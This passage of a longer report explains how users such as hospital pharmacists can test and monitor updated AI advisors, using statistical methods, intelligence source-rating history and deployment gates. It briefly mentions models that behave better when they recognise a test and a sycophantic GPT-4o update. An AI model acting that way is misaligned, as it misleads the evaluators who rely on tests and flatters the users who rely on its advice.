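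The effect can be much larger. In Qiu (2026), *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, a model answered school math problems made by changing the names and numbers in templates. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of its score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates. A pharmacist who turned ten good questions into 100 by changing the patients' ages would have the same problem.

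Comparing two versions on the same questions doesn't always remove the correlation between questions on the same subject, because an update can help in some subjects and hurt in others. Kotawala examined two models that were 6.6 points apart on a test of 12,032 questions. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect the gap. But the difference was concentrated in particular subjects, and correcting for this raised the number needed to 13,621, more than the whole test.

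A test with only a few groups can't reliably show how strongly results within a group are correlated, so Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results. The pharmacists could use the answers they saved from a previous update.

### Testing many topics at once

Overall accuracy can hide a drop in one topic, but testing each topic separately creates more chances for a false alarm. If the 500 questions cover ten topics and the pharmacists test each at the 5% level, an unchanged model has up to a 40% chance of failing at least one test.

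Suppose 50 of the questions are about doses for failing kidneys, and they account for 12 of the 40 negative flips and two of the 25 positive ones. Accuracy has fallen by 20 points on those questions and by about one point elsewhere. The exact two-sided p-value for the kidney questions is 0.013. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, here ten, so a topic needs a p-value below 0.005. Holm's method uses the same threshold for the smallest p-value but relaxes it for the next ones, to 0.05/9, then 0.05/8 and so on, stopping at the first failure. The kidney result isn't significant under either correction.

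If the pharmacists had named kidney doses in advance as their main concern, they could have tested that topic alone at the full 5% threshold, and 0.013 would have been below it. They should write down the few topics that matter most before they see any results. They can still examine the others, but should treat a surprising drop there as a reason to write new questions and test that topic again.

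Correcting for multiple comparisons often changes the conclusion. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a comparison between Gemini and Grok had a p-value of 0.035, but correcting for four comparisons with Holm's method raised it to 0.104.

Kübler and colleagues propose a test for updates that may have damaged only one task. It finds the task with the most striking drop, then simulates how striking the worst drop would be if each changed answer were equally likely to have become right or wrong. For one compressed Llama model, overall accuracy fell by only 0.11 points, and a test on all the questions together gave a p-value of 0.21, while the worst-drop test gave 0.014. They suggest flagging a model if any of three such tests gives a p-value below the limit, but this can make false alarms up to three times as likely as with a single test.

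### Showing that nothing got much worse

Suppose the pharmacists' next update leaves the score at 430 out of 500, with 32 flips in each direction. The test finds no drop, but this doesn't prove that the new version is as good as the old one, because the 95% interval runs from 3.1 points worse to 3.1 points better. A smaller test would find "no significant drop" even more often, because it would miss more real drops.

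A non-inferiority test requires evidence that the new version is not unacceptably worse than the old one. The tester sets a margin, the largest acceptable loss, before seeing any results. The new version passes only if the whole 95% interval for the loss lies below the margin. According to *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), this is the same as a one-sided test at the 2.5% level.

The cost of mistakes should determine the margin. Suppose the new version saves the hospitals $2,000 in staff time per 1,000 questions, while each extra wrong answer costs $100 on average to catch and correct. Twenty extra errors would cancel the saving, so the margin is 20 in 1,000, or two points. An update that scores the same as the old version on 500 questions fails this test, because its true accuracy could be as much as 3.1 points lower. Even if the two versions are equally accurate, the pharmacists would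 need about 2,550 questions to have an 80% chance of showing that the loss is less than two points.

Medical researchers use the same method to decide whether a gentler treatment is good enough. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The trial used a margin of eight percentage points and a somewhat narrower 90% interval. The main outcome differed by 0.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 3.9, so the trial showed non-inferiority.

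Language models don't always pass so clearly. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested whether compressed coding models scored less than three points below fuller versions on about 542 tasks. After Holm's correction for multiple tests, the 3-billion-parameter model passed easily, but the 1.5-billion and 7-billion models narrowly missed, both with p-values of 0.051.

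A large test, by contrast, can detect a real drop that is too small to matter. In *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models did measurably better in one language than the other, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within the ten-point margin. If users can't agree on a margin, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) suggests reporting the smallest margin the data support. For the original comparison of 430 and 415 right answers, that is about 6.1 points, which would be too wide for most hospitals.

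The pharmacists should also set a stricter margin for kidney doses and write enough questions to test it, because all ten correct answers lost in a two-point drop could be about kidney doses.

### Watching for drift every day

The tests above are for a single comparison, such as before and after an announced update. To catch silent updates, the pharmacists might have software ask the advisor questions every day. If they run an ordinary test on all the results so far each day, they will eventually get a false alarm. With 20 evenly spaced tests at the 5% level, an unchanged advisor has about a 25% chance of failing at least one, and more tests raise that chance. Li tried a common version of this practice, which re-tests a moving window of recent results whenever a new one arrives. It gave a false alarm on 75% of the simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

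A CUSUM chart, short for "cumulative sum", is designed for repeated checks. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for quality control. It adds up small shortfalls until they become too large to put down to luck:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *T* − *k* − *x*ₜ)

Here *x*ₜ is the day's score, *T* is the usual score and *k* is an allowance for small, harmless shortfalls. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a long run of good days can't offset a later decline. An alarm goes off when the sum reaches a limit *h*.

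Suppose the advisor usually gets 43 of 50 questions right each day, and the pharmacists choose *k* = 1 and *h* = 12. Each day they add 42 minus the score:

| Day | Right out of 50 | 42 minus the score | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | −2 | 0 |
| 2 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 43 | −1 | 0 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 39 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 41 | 1 | 6 |
| 7 | 40 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 41 | 1 | 9 |
| 9 | 39 | 3 | 12 (alarm) |

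An advisor with 86% accuracy scores 39 or lower on nearly one day in ten, so no single day here is unusual, but six poor days in a row are. If the answers are independent, these settings give a false alarm roughly once every eight months and detect a drop from 86% to 82% in about 11 days on average. A higher limit would make false alarms rarer but detection slower.

A CUSUM chart that runs long enough will raise a false alarm. An anytime-valid test keeps the chance of ever raising one below 5%, even if the tester checks the results after every answer and stops whenever she likes.

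One such test works like a series of bets. The pharmacist runs both versions and starts with an imaginary $1. Before each flip, she bets a fifth of her money, at even odds, that it will be negative. A negative flip multiplies her money by 1.2 and a positive one by 0.8. If the versions are equally accurate, the game is fair, and her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, by a theorem called Ville's inequality. So if she reaches $20, she can conclude that the new version is worse.

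With 40 negative flips and 25 positive ones, she would have 1.2⁴⁰ × 0.8²⁵ ≈ $5.55, well short of $20. If flips continued in the same proportion, she would reach $20 after about 114 flips in total, or roughly 870 questions. The freedom to look at the results at any time makes the test more demanding, and Kotawala found that it roughly doubled the number of questions required on one large benchmark. But it can save questions when the difference is big, because the tester can stop early. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten tests, notes that close comparisons may still need almost the whole set.

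This kind of test can be slow to detect a change after a long stable period. After 100 negative and 100 positive flips, the pharmacist would have less than two cents left and would have to win back the losses before the test could raise an alarm. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026), a study of monitoring for models that predict loan defaults, uses methods that restart the test to handle later changes.

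Pooling topics can hide a decline from any of these methods. When Li simulated a mild decline in one topic, a monitor that combined all the topics never detected it, while separate monitors for each topic did. The pharmacists could run one chart for kidney doses and another for everything else. Because two charts create more chances for a false alarm, each would need higher limits.

### Measuring drift in confidence

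An advisor's stated confidence can drift even when its accuracy doesn't. The Brier score, the average squared error in stated confidence, reflects both, but testers can separate them by comparing each level of stated confidence with the advisor's accuracy at that level.

Suppose the old version states 90% confidence on 400 of the 500 questions and gets 360 right, and states 70% on the other 100 and gets 70 right. Its confidence matches its accuracy at both levels, and its Brier score is 0.114. The new version states 95% on every question but gets only 415 right, for a score of about 0.156. The new version is therefore worse by 0.0415 in all:

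| Source of the loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy | 0.83 × 0.17 − 0.86 × 0.14 | 0.0207 |
| No longer separating safer answers from riskier ones | 0.86 × 0.14 − 0.114 | 0.0064 |
| Overconfidence | (0.95 − 0.83)² | 0.0144 |

The second loss is the smallest, but it may matter most to the pharmacist because she can no longer tell from the new version which answers to look up. If she treats 90% as safe enough, she will act on 85 errors instead of 40.

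McNemar's test only works on right-or-wrong results, so it doesn't apply to Brier scores. For these, the pharmacists can calculate the change in squared error on each question and use Miller's standard error for paired differences. Kotawala recommends a paired bootstrap for graded scores, which resamples the questions at random, with repeats, thousands of times and measures how much the average difference varies. To monitor confidence continuously, the pharmacists could use bets like those above. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) explains how to replace ordinary p-values with this kind of evidence in calibration checks.

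### Rare and catastrophic advice

Average accuracy is nearly useless for detecting rare, disastrous errors. Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take methotrexate once a week, and taking it every day by mistake can kill them. Suppose one question in 1,000 depends on this, and an update raises the advisor's error rate on such questions from 2% to 20%. Overall accuracy falls by less than 0.02 percentage points, and a random set of 500 questions has about a 61% chance of containing no such question.

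The pharmacists should therefore write a separate set of dangerous cases. With 100 such cases, they would expect about two failures from the old version and 20 from the new one, a difference they would be very unlikely to miss. The cases should differ in more than wording, or they will give much less evidence than 100 distinct cases would.

Evaluators can reject an update without a p-value if the updated advisor recommends a lethal dose every time they repeat the question. If the failure appears only once, they should ask the question many more times to estimate how often it happens.

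A perfect score on 100 independent cases is less conclusive, because the advisor could still fail on about 3% of such cases. If the true failure rate is *f*, the chance of no failures is (1 − *f*)¹⁰⁰, which drops to 5% when *f* is about 3%. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 cases without a mistake. Few hospitals could write that many, so the pharmacists would still have to check methotrexate doses themselves.

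## What does the assessment of intelligence sources teach about updated models?

While the pharmacists collect hundreds of answers from the new version, they must decide how far to rely on the old version's record. Intelligence officers have long had the same problem with informants. An informant who was right for two years may lose his access, start inventing stories for money or switch sides, and his reports will still arrive under the same code name. Anyone whose AI advisor has just been updated can learn from the methods that intelligence services developed for rating such sources and from the failures of those methods.

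### The Admiralty code

Most Western services rate reports with some form of the Admiralty code, which Britain's Naval Intelligence Division developed around the time of the Second World War. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. NATO later adopted the code. Each report gets a letter for its source and a number for its content:

| Source reliability | Information credibility |
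|---|---|
| A: Completely reliable | 1: Confirmed by other sources |
| B: Usually reliable | 2: Probably true |
| C: Fairly reliable | 3: Possibly true |
| D: Not usually reliable | 4: Doubtful |
| E: Unreliable | 5: Improbable |
| F: Reliability cannot be judged | 6: Truth cannot be judged |

The letter depends mainly on the source's past. A source with a history of complete reliability gets an A, and one with a history of false information gets an E. The number depends on whether the report itself makes sense, fits what else is known and has confirmation from independent sources.

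An officer gives F to a source with no adequate record, such as someone reporting for the first time, who may turn out to be excellent or useless. Neither F nor 6 is the lowest grade on its scale.

NATO tells raters to judge the source and the information separately. An officer should rate a trusted agent's report A5 if it contradicts all the other evidence, and a known liar's report E1 if three independent sources have confirmed it. An officer who rates the first report A1 because the agent is usually right discards the best clue that something may have happened to the agent.

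### How officers use the code in practice

Raters often don't judge a source's reliability separately from the accuracy of its information. *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence* (Samet, 1975) describes a US Army field exercise that Baker, McKendry and Mace studied in 1968. Fewer than half of the reports carried both ratings. Of those that did, 87% had a letter and number of matching rank, such as A1, B2 or C3, and 74% were rated B2.

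Good sources should produce more true reports than bad ones, so the two ratings should match to some extent. But three-quarters of the reports with both ratings are "usually reliable" and "probably true", most likely because busy officers were writing down a default, and a rating that hardly varies doesn't help anyone choose between two reports.

Samet then tested how officers read the code. He gave 37 Army captains, who were finishing an intelligence course, the same set of tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the captains were told that a computer fault had erased one of a report's two ratings, and they had to estimate the chance of each possible missing value. Ten treated the scales as independent and gave every value the same chance. The other 27 expected the ratings to match, so if the source was rated C, they thought the information was most likely rated 3.

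In another task, they estimated the probability that a report was true. These are some of their average answers:

| | Source A | Source C | Source E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information 1** | 96% | 87% | 75% |
| **Information 3** | 74% | 60% | 40% |
| **Information 5** | 38% | 25% | 14% |

The captains gave more weight to the credibility number than to the reliability letter. Dropping one grade in credibility lowered the estimate about as much as dropping two grades in reliability. When they had to choose between a report with the better source and one with the better information, they chose the better information 72% of the time in the first session and 78% in the second.

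Individual captains understood the labels differently, which the averages don't show. When they saw only the source's rating, some thought a report from a "fairly reliable" (C) source had a 40% chance of being true, and others thought 80%. For a "not usually reliable" (D) source, the estimates ranged from 15% to 70%. The captains mostly agreed on the order of the ratings, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, but some gave a report from a D source a higher chance of being true than others gave a report from a C source.

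Samet suggested replacing both scales with a single probability that the report is true, based on all the evidence, including the source's measured record. In a questionnaire after the experiment, 21 of the 37 captains favored some kind of single scale. Numbers would reduce the confusion over labels, but if a source later proves to be a fraud, an analyst with only the combined figure can't tell how much of it came from trust in that source.

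### Criticism and later experiments

Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, in *Improving Information Evaluation for Intelligence Production* (2019), argue that such scales tend to mask subjective judgment more than they guide it. The ratings look more precise than they are, because the standards don't specify how many failures turn a B into a C. A single letter also can't show that a source is competent on one subject and ignorant of another. The credibility ratings mix how a report was checked ("confirmed by other sources") with how likely it is to be true ("probably true"), even though several sources can confirm the same rumor. Irwin and Mandel want to replace the one all-purpose scale with flexible guidance, including questions that analysts should routinely ask about a source and its information. They have since suggested having several people rate the same information and combining their judgments.

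Experiments have also tested what happens when the two ratings conflict. Mandel, Irwin and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-informational cue inconsistency and judgment of information accuracy*, had small groups of analysts judge the same codes twice. Their judgments seemed less stable for conflicting codes such as A5 and E1 than for matching ones such as A1. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of source reliability and information credibility on judgments of information*, tested this again with 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public, and found that the earlier result may have come from the scoring method. That method tended to record larger errors for judgments near the middle of the scale, where judgments of conflicting codes usually fall. With a different method, which has a slight bias in the opposite direction, judgments were most stable for moderately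 conflicting codes such as A3, in both the new data and the old. It is therefore still unclear whether conflicting ratings make people's judgments less stable.

Kelly and colleagues also report that analysts thought E1 information was more likely to be accurate than A5 information, but rated the A5 information as more *trustworthy*. Both questions were about the information, but the word "trustworthy" apparently led people to think about the source, even when they had direct evidence about what was said. Someone who asks "Do I trust this?" about an AI model's answer may similarly end up judging the brand rather than the answer.

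People also have trouble with sources that they can't rate. Under standard theory, they should treat a source whose accuracy might be high or low as if it were medium. In the laboratory experiment in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, people reacted to such sources less than the theory prescribes, especially when the news was good. Stock prices showed the same pattern when financial analysts with no track record issued earnings forecasts. This suggests that some users will be too wary of an advisor that they know is new. When an update keeps the old name, users can more easily make the opposite mistake and trust it too much, because they may not realize that the source is unrated.

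### German agents under British control

In September 1940, a German agent named Wulf Schmidt parachuted into England with a radio. The British caught him within a day and persuaded him to work for them. MI5, the British security service, gave him the code name Tate, and for more than four years he sent his controllers in Hamburg the reports that MI5 wanted them to read. The controllers were so pleased that they awarded him the Iron Cross.

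Tate was one of dozens of double agents. J. C. Masterman chaired the committee that decided what they could report. In his official account of the operation, written in 1945 and published in 1972 as *The Double-Cross System*, he claimed that "we actively ran and controlled the German espionage system in this country."

The Germans checked their agents' records, but MI5 controlled what went into them. It let the agents send a lot of true information that was harmless or would arrive too late to be useful. A German officer who checked these reports would have found many of them accurate and concluded that the agent was still reliable. He couldn't tell from their accuracy that MI5 was now choosing which truths to send and saving the lies for when they mattered most.

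The most important lies concerned the Allied invasion of France. Juan Pujol, whom the British called Garbo, was a Spaniard who had offered himself to German intelligence to deceive it. He and his MI5 case officer invented a network of 27 subagents, with their own jobs, travels and expenses. On June 9, 1944, three days after the Allies landed in Normandy, Garbo told the Germans that the landings were a diversion and that the main attack would fall near Calais. Germany kept strong forces there for weeks. Historians disagree about how much of this was due to Garbo, since the deception also used dummy equipment and false radio traffic.

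Garbo's subagents didn't exist, and MI5 was coordinating what the other agents in Britain said. A German analyst who compared all their reports would have found them reassuringly consistent, but he couldn't have learned from this whether they were true. For that he needed evidence that didn't come through MI5, such as thorough aerial photography, which German aircraft seldom managed to bring back from Britain by 1944. The British had an independent check on whether the Germans believed the story, because they were reading German intelligence's coded messages.

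### Curveball

An Iraqi engineer known as Curveball sought asylum in Germany and told the German foreign intelligence service that Iraq had built mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. He made this up on his own, without being recruited by a hostile service. The US commission on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reconstructed in its 2005 report how his story reached Washington.

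The Germans passed what Curveball told them to a branch of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which sent out almost 100 reports between January 2000 and September 2001. The branch saw its role as relaying the information and did little to check the source. The Germans wouldn't let American officers question Curveball. In October 2002, a formal estimate by the US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had mobile facilities for producing biological agents, and it based that judgment almost entirely on his information. Secretary of State Colin Powell repeated the claim at the United Nations on February 5, 2003, six weeks before the invasion.

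All one hundred reports came from one man whom almost no American official had met, so they were weaker evidence than a hundred independent reports would have been. The agencies also cited other sources, including a defector supplied by an Iraqi exile group. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice in May 2002 warning that this defector was a fabricator, but it didn't withdraw his original report. Analysts therefore kept using it, and his claim also appeared in Powell's speech.

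Some clues that Curveball was unreliable were available before the war. He had described trailers driving in and out of a particular site, but satellite photographs showed a wall blocking the way, and some CIA officers doubted him. When the CIA finally got to question him in person in March 2004, he couldn't explain the contradictions, and in May the agency withdrew his reports. In 2011 he admitted to the *Guardian* that he had lied.

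German intelligence in 1944 and American intelligence in 2002 made different mistakes. The Germans trusted agents whose loyalties had changed since they were first vetted. They needed to revalidate those agents, which means examining a source afresh instead of adding each new report to the old file. The Americans had never properly vetted Curveball and were reading other people's summaries of what he said, so they needed direct access to him. In both cases, the analysts also mistook repetition for corroboration.

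### Rating an updated advisor

The simplest lesson for the pharmacist is to rate a version rather than a brand. She can't give a lasting rating to an alias either, because the model behind it can change. Her notes should say which model gave each answer, through which app, with which settings and on what date. "Usually reliable" is too vague, as Samet's captains showed. "Right on 57 of 60 checked questions about routine interactions" will mean the same thing to her colleagues, and to her in a year's time.

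She should also keep a separate rating for each subject. Curveball really was an engineer and had worked at the site he described, which made the rest of his story seem more credible than it was. An advisor that explains drug interactions well may be poor at calculating doses, and an update can improve one and worsen the other, as happened with law and economics when Qwen 3 replaced Qwen 2.5.

*Source Reliability Is Not a Property of the Source*, an OSINTion article for people who gather intelligence from public material, warns that a source that was reliable six months ago isn't automatically reliable today. Its examples include websites that someone has quietly updated to serve new interests. Even when an update to an AI advisor is well meant, the new version hasn't yet earned the old version's reliability grade. The strict rule for new sources would give it an F, but that would ignore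 how much most versions have in common with their predecessors. The code has no grade for a new source that is descended from one already graded.

Keeping the second scale is useful too, because the pharmacist can judge an answer without having rated its source. If a new version recommends a dose and her reference book gives the same one, the answer is roughly an F1, and she can use it. If a version with an excellent record recommends three times the usual dose, the answer is an A5. The dose may correctly reflect something unusual about the patient, but it is much more likely to be a mistake, and possibly the first sign of a regression.

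The raw source is harder to reach when a hospital buys an app that shows only a green tick or a short summary. The tick might reflect a careful answer from the model, or the app might have dropped a warning that followed the answer. Staff who can see the model's full answer and know which version produced it can at least work out whether the model, the app or the original question caused an error. Without that information, they are in much the same position as the analysts who had nearly 100 reports about Curveball's claims but could not question him.

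### Two products, one source

Suppose the pharmacist asks two medical apps whether a combination is safe, and both say yes. If each is right 90% of the time and "safe" and "unsafe" were equally likely beforehand, one such answer leaves a 10% chance of error. If the apps make mistakes independently, the chance that both are wrong falls a great deal:

(0.1 × 0.1)/(0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 1/82, or about 1.2%

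But if both apps run on the same model and the second repeats the first one's answer, the chance of error is still 10%, eight times what she would think.

Most real cases fall between these two. Two apps built on one model may have different system prompts and search different documents, and sampling sometimes makes even identical apps disagree. Their agreement therefore gives some protection against a random slip, but little against a mistake the model learned in training, since both apps will probably make it. Models from different companies can also share mistakes if they learned from the same faulty web page.

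The same caution applies when a new version agrees with the old one. Developers often train both on much of the same material, and sometimes train new models on text that older ones wrote, which is how OpenAI's goblins passed from one version to the next. If both versions give the same advice, the update probably hasn't changed that answer, but their agreement is poor evidence that the answer was right.

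People find it hard to account for this kind of dependence. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) studied people using a standard intelligence technique in which the analyst compares each piece of evidence with several competing explanations. Participants tended to count two perfectly correlated clues as separate evidence, and making the overlap more obvious strengthened this tendency. Reminding users that two apps share a model therefore probably isn't enough. It is safer to record the underlying model beside each answer and count each model once.

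For serious questions, the pharmacist needs a source whose errors have different causes from the model's, such as a reference book, a colleague who hasn't seen the model's answer, or the patient's laboratory results. If the app found its answer in the same reference book, she should check that it copied the passage correctly, but a match isn't independent evidence that the passage is right.

### A discounted track record

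A colleague of the pharmacist checked 200 randomly chosen answers from an old version and found that 180 (90%) were right. After an update, he checked 20 of the new version's answers, and 14 (70%) were right. How reliable should he think the new version is?

He could ignore the update and add everything together, or he could throw away the old record and use only the 20 new answers. Between these extremes, he can count each old answer as a fraction *w* of a new one:

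estimate = (180*w* + 14)/(200*w* + 20)

With *w* = 1 the old record carries over in full, and the estimate is 194/220, or 88%. With *w* = 0 the estimate is 70%. If he gives old answers a tenth of the weight of new ones, the old record counts as 18 right answers out of 20, and the estimate is 32/40, or 80%.

Statisticians call this a power prior because it raises the likelihood of the old data to the power *w* before combining it with the new data. Medical researchers use it to borrow information from earlier trials that were similar but not identical to the current one.

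The choice of weight makes a large difference here, because the colleague might be happy to spot-check an advisor that is wrong 12% of the time but unwilling to use one that is wrong 30% of the time.

### Choosing the weight

The right weight depends on how much accuracy usually changes from one version to the next. The old record can be a misleading guide to the new version for two reasons. The 200 questions may have been lucky or unlucky, which contributes a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, where *p* is the old accuracy and *n* the number of answers. The update may also have shifted the true accuracy. If such shifts are typically of size τ, up or down, they add a variance of τ². The old record is then worth as many new answers as would give the same total variance, which works out to a weight of

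*w* = 1/(1 + *n*τ²/(*p*(1 − *p*)))

For the colleague, *n* is 200 and *p* is 0.9. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% range for the new version's accuracy.

| Typical shift between versions | Weight | Old record counts as | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 200 answers | 88% | 84–92% |
| 3 points | 1/3 | 67 answers | 85% | 78–93% |
| 6.4 points | 1/10 | 20 answers | 80% | 68–92% |
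| Too large for the old record to help | 0 | 0 answers | 70% | 50–90% |

A weight of one tenth therefore suits someone who expects an update to change accuracy by six or seven points on the questions he asks. A change of that size is plausible, since GPT-4 lost about four points on medical licensing questions between March and June 2023, and accuracy within a single subject can change more than the average does.

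The formula also limits how much an old record can count, so even years of good experience with earlier versions can't replace checking the current one. With typical shifts of 6.4 points, 200 old answers count as 20 new ones, but 2,000 count as only about 22.

If the colleague has his own records from several updates, he can estimate the typical shift from them, but he should allow for some of the apparent shift being chance. Otherwise he has to use a figure from published comparisons of similar versions on similar questions. He should assume a small shift if the provider says it has fixed one narrow bug, and a large one if a new generation has replaced the old. If the two versions answer his own questions similarly, that is a better reason for a high weight than a similar name.

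He should choose a weight before he sees the new answers. Otherwise, if he likes the new version, he may be tempted to choose a weight that makes it look good. The new answers can still show that his assumption was wrong. If the new version were right 90% of the time, it would make six or more mistakes in 20 answers only about 1% of the time. Such a result would be hard to reconcile with full carry-over and would give him good reason to lower the weight. He should also lower it if the new version does surprisingly well, since that too suggests that the old record is a poor guide.

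Giving the old record too much weight does more lasting damage than giving it too little. Suppose the colleague goes on checking until he has 200 answers from the new version, and 140 are right. With full weight on the old record, he would still estimate 80%, although only 70% of the new answers were right. With a weight of one tenth, he would estimate 72%. If the new version had got 180 right, any weight would give 90%. A low weight makes his estimate somewhat less precise in the first few weeks, but makes little difference after that.

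The harm a mistake could cause matters too, but it is better not to let it affect the weight given to old answers. The user should estimate the advisor's reliability as accurately as possible, and can then require a higher estimate before relying on it for something dangerous. For doses in kidney failure, the pharmacist might refuse to skip a check because of any old answers. That precaution would be sensible even if she expected the new version to be just as good.

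None of this works if the 20 new answers are a biased selection. If the colleague checked only answers that looked odd, 14 right out of 20 might be respectable. He also needs a separate tally for answers the model states confidently, because the old rule about which answers to look up may deserve no weight even when the old accuracy figure deserves a lot.

### Where models differ from human sources

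An intelligence officer can't ask an agent the same question 50 times without making him suspicious, bored or angry, and the agent will remember his earlier answers. A model in a new conversation with memory switched off has no record of earlier answers, so the pharmacist can repeat questions, reword them and mix in ones whose answers she knows. Tate's controllers in Hamburg might have uncovered him if they could have asked him a few hundred test questions in one evening.

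She can often question the old version alongside the new one, as long as the provider still offers it, whereas no intelligence service could question the Schmidt of August 1940 alongside the Schmidt of October. When she has both versions, comparing them directly is much better than guessing from the typical shift. The discounted record is mainly useful until she has made that comparison, or when the old version is no longer available.

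Another difference is that MI5 chose true reports to protect its lies, whereas most regressions are accidents that nobody is trying to hide. Regressions also tend to make ordinary answers worse along with important ones, so random checks reveal more about a model than they did about Tate. The exceptions are dishonest resellers and models that behave better when they recognize a test.

In other ways, a model is less dependable than an agent. Schmidt was the same person after his capture, with the same training and knowledge, even though his reports now served someone else. An update can replace the source entirely, as happened when Together AI redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a newer one. After such a change, a weight near zero is the best starting point, however good the old record was.

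Providers occasionally reverse an update. When OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 and restored the previous version, users' records from before the update became relevant again. Users could give those records nearly full weight after a few checks to confirm that the old version was back.

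## What should users and institutions do when a model is updated?

The pharmacist can give the earlier version's track record less weight and still use it to decide how much to trust a new version she has barely tested. An institution that hears about an update in advance can test the new version before anyone relies on it, then reject it or accept it only for some tasks.

### One update in a hospital

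Suppose the pharmacist's hospital runs its drug advisor on a pinned snapshot, and the provider gives 60 days' notice before retiring it. The hospital puts her in charge of the change. She writes down what the new version must achieve before she sees any of its answers.

She and her colleagues at other hospitals have by now saved 3,000 questions from past cases, plus 100 dangerous ones. They spend the first two weeks running both versions on all of them:

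| Questions | Rule for the new version | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 on drug interactions | Loss below two points, with 95% confidence | 110 | 130 | Pass |
| 600 on doses for failing kidneys | No drop larger than chance explains | 48 | 24 | Fail |
| 100 dangerous cases, five runs each | No dangerous answer in any run | 0 | 0 | Pass |

The new version answers 20 more interaction questions correctly than the old one, with a 95% interval from a loss of 0.4 percentage points to a gain of 2.1. It answers 24 fewer kidney-dose questions correctly, a drop of four percentage points that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Over all 3,000 questions it gets only four fewer right, so a rule based on the average would probably have approved the update.

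The kidney rule is weaker than she would like, because 600 questions are too few to rule out a small loss. Staff would therefore have kept looking up every kidney dose even if the new version had passed.

The hospital can use the new version for drug interactions and keep the old one for kidney doses until the provider retires it. Meanwhile, the pharmacist can rewrite the advisor's instructions and retest the new version on fresh kidney questions, so that she doesn't just tune the instructions to the old questions.

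In the third and fourth weeks, one ward uses the new version for interactions. This can reveal faults that saved questions miss, such as an app that cuts off the new version's longer answers. If a fault affects one answer in 200, 500 answers have a 92% chance of including at least one example. Someone still has to notice it, so she checks a random sample. A more cautious hospital could start with a shadow run, in which its software sends each question to both versions but shows staff only the old one's answer.

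She also decides beforehand what would make the hospital roll back to the old version. One potentially lethal answer might be enough. The technicians should restore the old instructions along with the old model, and practice the switch once before they need it. Rollback works only until the provider retires the old version, so a trial that starts on day 55 leaves little time to roll back. Rolling back also can't undo advice that staff have already followed. To find the patients affected, the hospital needs to know which version gave each answer.

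Finally, she writes a short record of the two model names, the settings and instructions, the test results, the decision and who made it. The record also lists what the new version does badly, which is the part her colleagues will use most.

A law office could follow the same steps with questions from closed cases, after removing details that identify clients. Each saved answer would need a date and a jurisdiction, because a new ruling can make a right answer wrong. Dangerous errors would include missed filing deadlines and citations to judgments that don't exist.

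### The framework in *Test Before You Deploy*

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose a framework for software companies that closely resembles this procedure. It has three parts:

- Production contracts are explicit rules for what the model must do, with measurable limits.
- A risk-category test suite groups the test prompts by what could go wrong and scores each group separately.
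- Compatibility gates compare those scores with the contract and hold the update for review if any group fails.

Their example is an assistant that writes code for a company's servers. The contract might require more than 95% of the assistant's database code to pass the tests, all its structured output to have the right format, and none of its code to contain a security violation. A failure leads to a review, after which the company might change the prompt, alter its workflow or switch to a fallback. The customer writes the contract because the provider's tests can't cover every customer's needs.

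The evidence for the framework is thin. The researchers wrote 25 prompts covering login functions, data checking and structured output, and ran each one three to five times by hand on seven Claude models in the web app. Login and database code stayed stable, while structured output varied more. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when asked for Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in unrequested data. Faults like these can break a program while barely changing an average score.

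But several of the models differ in size and price and aren't successive versions of one another, so updates don't explain all the differences. The paper also reports that Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests that a silent change was the cause. Ordinary sampling could explain this just as well, since other prompts also passed on one run and failed on another.

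Chishti and colleagues call their work exploratory and say they chose their limits by intuition. They didn't test whether companies that use such gates have fewer bad updates. The case for the framework rests mostly on older evidence that averages hide regressions, and on the success of similar gates in ordinary software. This is probably enough to justify a gate that takes little effort to run, but not to determine how strict a hospital should make it.

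### How much notice providers give

The hospital's plan depends on having 60 days. The main providers set out their terms in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Google's changelog for the Gemini API and, for business customers, Google Cloud's *Model versions*. These were the terms in the latest copies, from May 2026 for Google Cloud and from October to December for the others:

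| Service | Notice before retirement | What happens to later requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | At least 6 months | They fail |
| OpenAI, specialized variants and image models | At least 3 months | They fail |
| OpenAI, preview models | Sometimes only 2 weeks | They fail |
| Anthropic, public models on its own platforms | At least 60 days | They fail |
| Google, Gemini API | No minimum in the changelog | They fail or go to a newer model |
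| Google Cloud | Date announced after the next stable version appears | They usually fail |

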